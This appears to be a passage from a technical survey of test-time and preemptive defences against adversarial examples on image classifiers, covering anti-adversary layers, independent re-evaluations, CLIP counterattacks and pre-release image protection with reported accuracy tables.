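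The defender uses ŷ because the true class is usually unknown, and whether ŷ is right depends on who moves first. In the example of the logistic classifier with 100 features, the input has a margin of 2, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 lowers the margin by 2.5. If the defender moves first with η = 0.25, the margin rises to 4.5, the attack lowers it to 2, and the classifier is still right. If the attacker moves first, the margin is already −0.5 when the defender receives the input, so ŷ is the wrong class. The defender's step then lowers the margin to −3, and the true class's probability falls from 0.38 to 0.05.

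Changing the input before the attack also raises the perturbation budget an attacker needs from 0.2 to 0.45, whereas softening the outputs by dividing the logits by 10 leaves it at 0.2.

### The anti-adversary layer

*Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2021) adds this step as a layer in front of a trained classifier, which needs no retraining. For every input at test time, the layer finds the predicted label ŷ, takes two steps with η = 0.15 and passes the result to the classifier. Each step is almost five times the usual CIFAR-10 attack budget.

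Against AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, the layer raised robust accuracy from 60.5% to 79.2% on a strong adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and from 29.2% to 39.6% on a similar CIFAR-100 network. Clean accuracy did not change. The layer also protected an ordinarily trained ImageNet network against NES, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs. After 10,000 queries per image, accuracy was 21% without the layer and 66% with it.

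None of these attacks was designed for the layer. Alfarra and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the layer and attacks the bare classifier without it. Any image that fools the bare classifier makes ŷ wrong, and the layer then strengthens the error. By this argument, the bare classifier's robust accuracy is an upper bound for the protected one, not a lower bound as they conclude. Since the layer also keeps correct predictions correct, the two accuracies should be equal. They regard this attacker as the least realistic and recommend the layer mainly against black-box attacks.

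They also prove that some simple attacks need more steps against the layer. However, the proof adds the layer's correction to the attacker's own image after every step. In a real attack, the layer changes only the copy inside the classifier and leaves the attacker's image as it was.

### Independent tests of test-time defences

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defences that run an iterative computation on each input. For the anti-adversary layer, they tested both the bare and the protected network on adversarial examples made against the bare one, and both scored 63.7%. Both scored 66.6% against RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted class. The layer's advantage therefore disappeared even in the black-box setting for which its designers had recommended it.

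Croce and colleagues explain that the layer makes the classifier's confidence high almost everywhere, which flattens the loss and causes numerical problems for attacks that use gradients or probabilities. This is another case of obfuscated gradients. The original experiments included attacks that use only the predicted class, but these lowered accuracy only from 88% on clean inputs to about 86%. Croce and colleagues suspect that these attacks were set up wrongly or stopped too early.

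The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for six of the nine defences. The second column compares each defence's time per prediction with the bare classifier's.

| Defence | Time | Originally reported | Re-tested | Bare classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Hedge defence | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Contrastive purification | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
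| AID-purifier | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Label-consistency purification | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Score-based purification | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Hedge defence is meant to avoid strengthening a wrong prediction. It raises the sum of the losses for all classes, on the theory that misclassified images have steeper gradients and therefore move more easily. With two classes, that sum is ζ(−m) + ζ(m), which grows as the margin m moves away from zero in either direction. Raising it therefore pushes the input further into the class already predicted, as the anti-adversary layer does.

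Label-consistency purification adjusts the image until the classifier gives similar outputs for two distorted versions of it. Its reported accuracy of 51.0% was measured on FGSM images made against the classifier without purification. In the original tests, FGSM was often stronger than PGD, which is a warning sign of an unreliable evaluation. Croce and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 3.7% with a 1,000-step attack that averaged the gradients over the intermediate images produced by purification.

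Score-based purification adds noise to ten copies of the image, cleans each with a generative model and averages the predicted probabilities, much like the soft smoothed classifier. It made an undefended classifier more robust, but added less than half the robustness its designers had reported. Its score of 33.7% is well below those of good adversarially trained networks.

Some of the overestimates arose because AutoAttack's software returns the original image when an attack fails. Testers who made images against the classifier without the defence and then passed them to the defended one were therefore partly testing on clean images. For one of the nine defences, replacing those clean images with the altered images from the failed attacks lowered robust accuracy from 60.9% to 52.2%.

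Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, openly relied on gradients that are hard to estimate. Their defence moves every input by up to 0.2 per feature towards the class to which a second network assigns the lowest probability, and trains the main classifier on the results. An attack with approximate gradients found adversarial examples when this transformation took at most two steps, but hardly any when it took more than four. This may be because the approximation gets worse with each step rather than because there are fewer adversarial examples.

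### Counterattacks since 2025

Several newer methods defend CLIP, a network that matches images with text descriptions. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) uses PGD to move the image's embedding, CLIP's internal representation of it, as far as possible from its starting point. This needs no label, so a wrong prediction cannot directly misguide it. But *ATAC* (2025) argues that leaving the wrong region does not necessarily move the embedding towards the right class.

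*Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) attributes the problem to a mismatch between the attacker's and defender's objectives. The attacker raised the loss for the true label, but the defender doesn't know that label and can only move away from the current embedding. The paper proposes adding a component perpendicular to the gradient so that the search covers more directions.

Counterattacking clean images can also cause errors. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) therefore runs the counterattack only when a test with strong noise shows an instability typical of attacked images. An attacker who knows this test could look for adversarial examples that don't show this instability.

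### Protecting an image before release

*Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (Moon, An and Song, 2022) defends against an attacker who intercepts a photo as a user uploads it. Because the user has the photo first, the defender can change it slightly before the attacker gets it, release the changed version and discard the original. The classifier's prediction still serves as the label, but it now comes from a clean image, and the method will protect a wrong prediction if the classifier gets that image wrong.

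A defender who only raises the classifier's confidence may leave the image open to attack. Suppose a classifier with one input feature is right between 0.40 and 0.62 and most confident at 0.55. The image is at 0.45, and the defender and attacker can each move it by up to 0.1. A defender who maximises confidence moves it to 0.55, from which an attacker can move it to 0.65 and cause an error. At 0.51 the image would be safe, because the attacker could reach only values between 0.41 and 0.61.

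Moon and colleagues therefore look for the released image x_r whose worst attacked version has the lowest loss:

minimise over x_r the maximum over x_a of L(x_a, ŷ),

where x_r stays within the defender's budget around the original and x_a stays within the attacker's budget around x_r. They solve this two-level problem approximately.

1. Start at the original image or at a random point within the defender's budget.
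2. Run PGD from several random points around the current x_r.
3. Average the gradients of the resulting losses with respect to x_r.
4. Move x_r against this average, and back within the budget if necessary.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

They tested the method on adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack and gave the defender and the attacker the same budget. An unaware attacker knows the classifier completely but treats the released image as the original. An aware attacker also knows the protection method and tries to reconstruct the original before attacking.

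| Dataset and budget | No protection | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per feature | 51.7% | 81.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 71.2% | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per feature | 27.5% | 47.1% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet, Euclidean 3.0 | 27.6% | 43.3% | 37.5% |

Under the per-feature budgets, the aware attacker does worse than the unaware one and never lowers accuracy below its clean value. This is because the test requires the aware attacker's image to lie within the budget of the discarded original, which the attacker has never seen, and most attempts fell outside it. An attacker who ignores this rule can attack the released image directly, as the unaware one does, so 81.7% is the safer figure for CIFAR-10.

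That figure is also more credible than the anti-adversary layer's 79.2%, because AutoAttack was built for ordinary fixed networks like the one attacked here, which has no extra step to distort its gradients. The protection is narrower, though, because it covers only images the defender has treated and does nothing against an attacker who submits their own.

Moon and colleagues also trained a network for this use. They moved each training image towards lower loss, then attacked it and trained on the result. Clean images can therefore lie near the decision boundary as long as the protected versions do not. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.5%, and accuracy against the unaware attacker rose from 81.7% to 82.9%.

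### Protecting images for smoothed classifiers

For a smoothed classifier, Moon and colleagues replace the PGD attack in step 2 with the attack on the soft smoothed classifier and leave the other steps unchanged. On CIFAR-10, with a noise level of σ = 0.1 and a Euclidean budget of 0.5, accuracy under PGD with ten restarts rose from 53.0% to 90.0% against the unaware attacker and to 80.7% against the aware one.

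Certified accuracy also rose, from 55.6% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, and from 12.7% to 27.9% on ImageNet at σ = 1. These gains are strong evidence that the released images are further from the smoothed classifier's decision boundary.

However, the certificate covers changes measured from the released image, while an aware attacker's budget is measured from the original. If the defender and the attacker each have a budget of 0.5, the final image can be up to 1.0 away from the released one, a distance the certificate does not cover.

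### A faster method that transfers to other networks

A person uploading a photo may not know which network will classify it. In *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) compute the protection without using that network. One network supplies the label, and a small adversarially trained network supplies the gradients. They smooth the gradient by averaging it over 20 noisy copies of the image.

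The method combines a "forward" move, which changes the image to lower the loss, with a "backward" move, which attacks the image and then reflects the result through the starting point, so that x becomes 2x − x_adv. Wang and colleagues argue that the forward move converges faster and the backward move transfers better. With a single step from the same point, the two moves are identical, because reversing a step up the gradient gives a step down it. Their results are consistent with this, since each move alone scored 86.5% against PGD. Using both scored 88.1%, but that gain may come simply from taking a second step.

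The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack when the attacker has the target network's gradients but doesn't know about the protection. The attack budget, measured from the released image, is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | No protection | Two-level method | Gradient smoothing | Time per image, two-level and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.0% | 82.2% | 86.3% | 33.92 s and 0.02 s |
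| ImageNet | 67.0% | 71.6% | 78.2% | 37.84 s and 0.26 s |

Clean accuracy also rose, from 93.9% to 95.9% on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that the label comes from a separate network chosen for its clean accuracy. When that network is right, the protection can lead the target model to classify correctly an image it would otherwise have misclassified.

Transfer depends on how closely the two networks' gradients agree. When the target was an adversarially trained transformer, its gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.49 with those of the small adversarially trained network, whose protection raised the transformer's robust accuracy under PGD from 60.2% to 78.7%. The gradients of two ordinarily trained networks had similarities of about 0.01 with the transformer's, and their protection raised its robust accuracy only to about 61%.

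The target network must also be somewhat robust for the protection to work. On an ordinarily trained network, protection raised accuracy under PGD from 0.0% to 0.4%, and computing the protection from the target's own gradients raised it only to 0.6%. In the linear example, a defensive step fully cancels an attack of the same size, but an ordinary deep network has adversarial examples in so many directions that moving away from some leaves others within reach.

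*Fast Preemptive Robustification* (2026) lists the two-level method and A⁵ among its predecessors. A⁵ computes protective changes with a certificate against bounded attacks. Wang and colleagues tested A⁵ on CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 8/255 and found no benefit, as it scored 73.7%, compared with 74.0% without protection.

### Reversing the protection

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker can remove the protection. The attacker applies the defence to the released image a second time, measures the change it makes and subtracts that change:

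x̃ = x_r − (D(x_r) − x_r),

where D is the defence. For a linear classifier, the second application repeats the first change exactly, as long as no budget or pixel limit interferes, and the attacker recovers the original. For deep networks, the recovery is approximate.

When the attacker had the network that supplied the gradients, this reversal lowered robust accuracy from 86.3% to 76.2%, removing about four-fifths of the gain over 74.0%. Against a two-step version of the two-level method, it lowered robust accuracy from 80.5% to 73.6%, removing the whole gain. Without the exact network, attempts at reversal distorted the image but did not cancel the protection. JPEG compression and cleaning with a diffusion model did not cancel it either.

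Wang and colleagues call it unrealistic for an attacker to have full access to the gradient network, since a user can keep it private like a secret key. But their experiments used public networks, and they acknowledge that an attacker could try the reversal with each of the well-known ones. They suggest training a private network, which need not be large but does require adversarial training.
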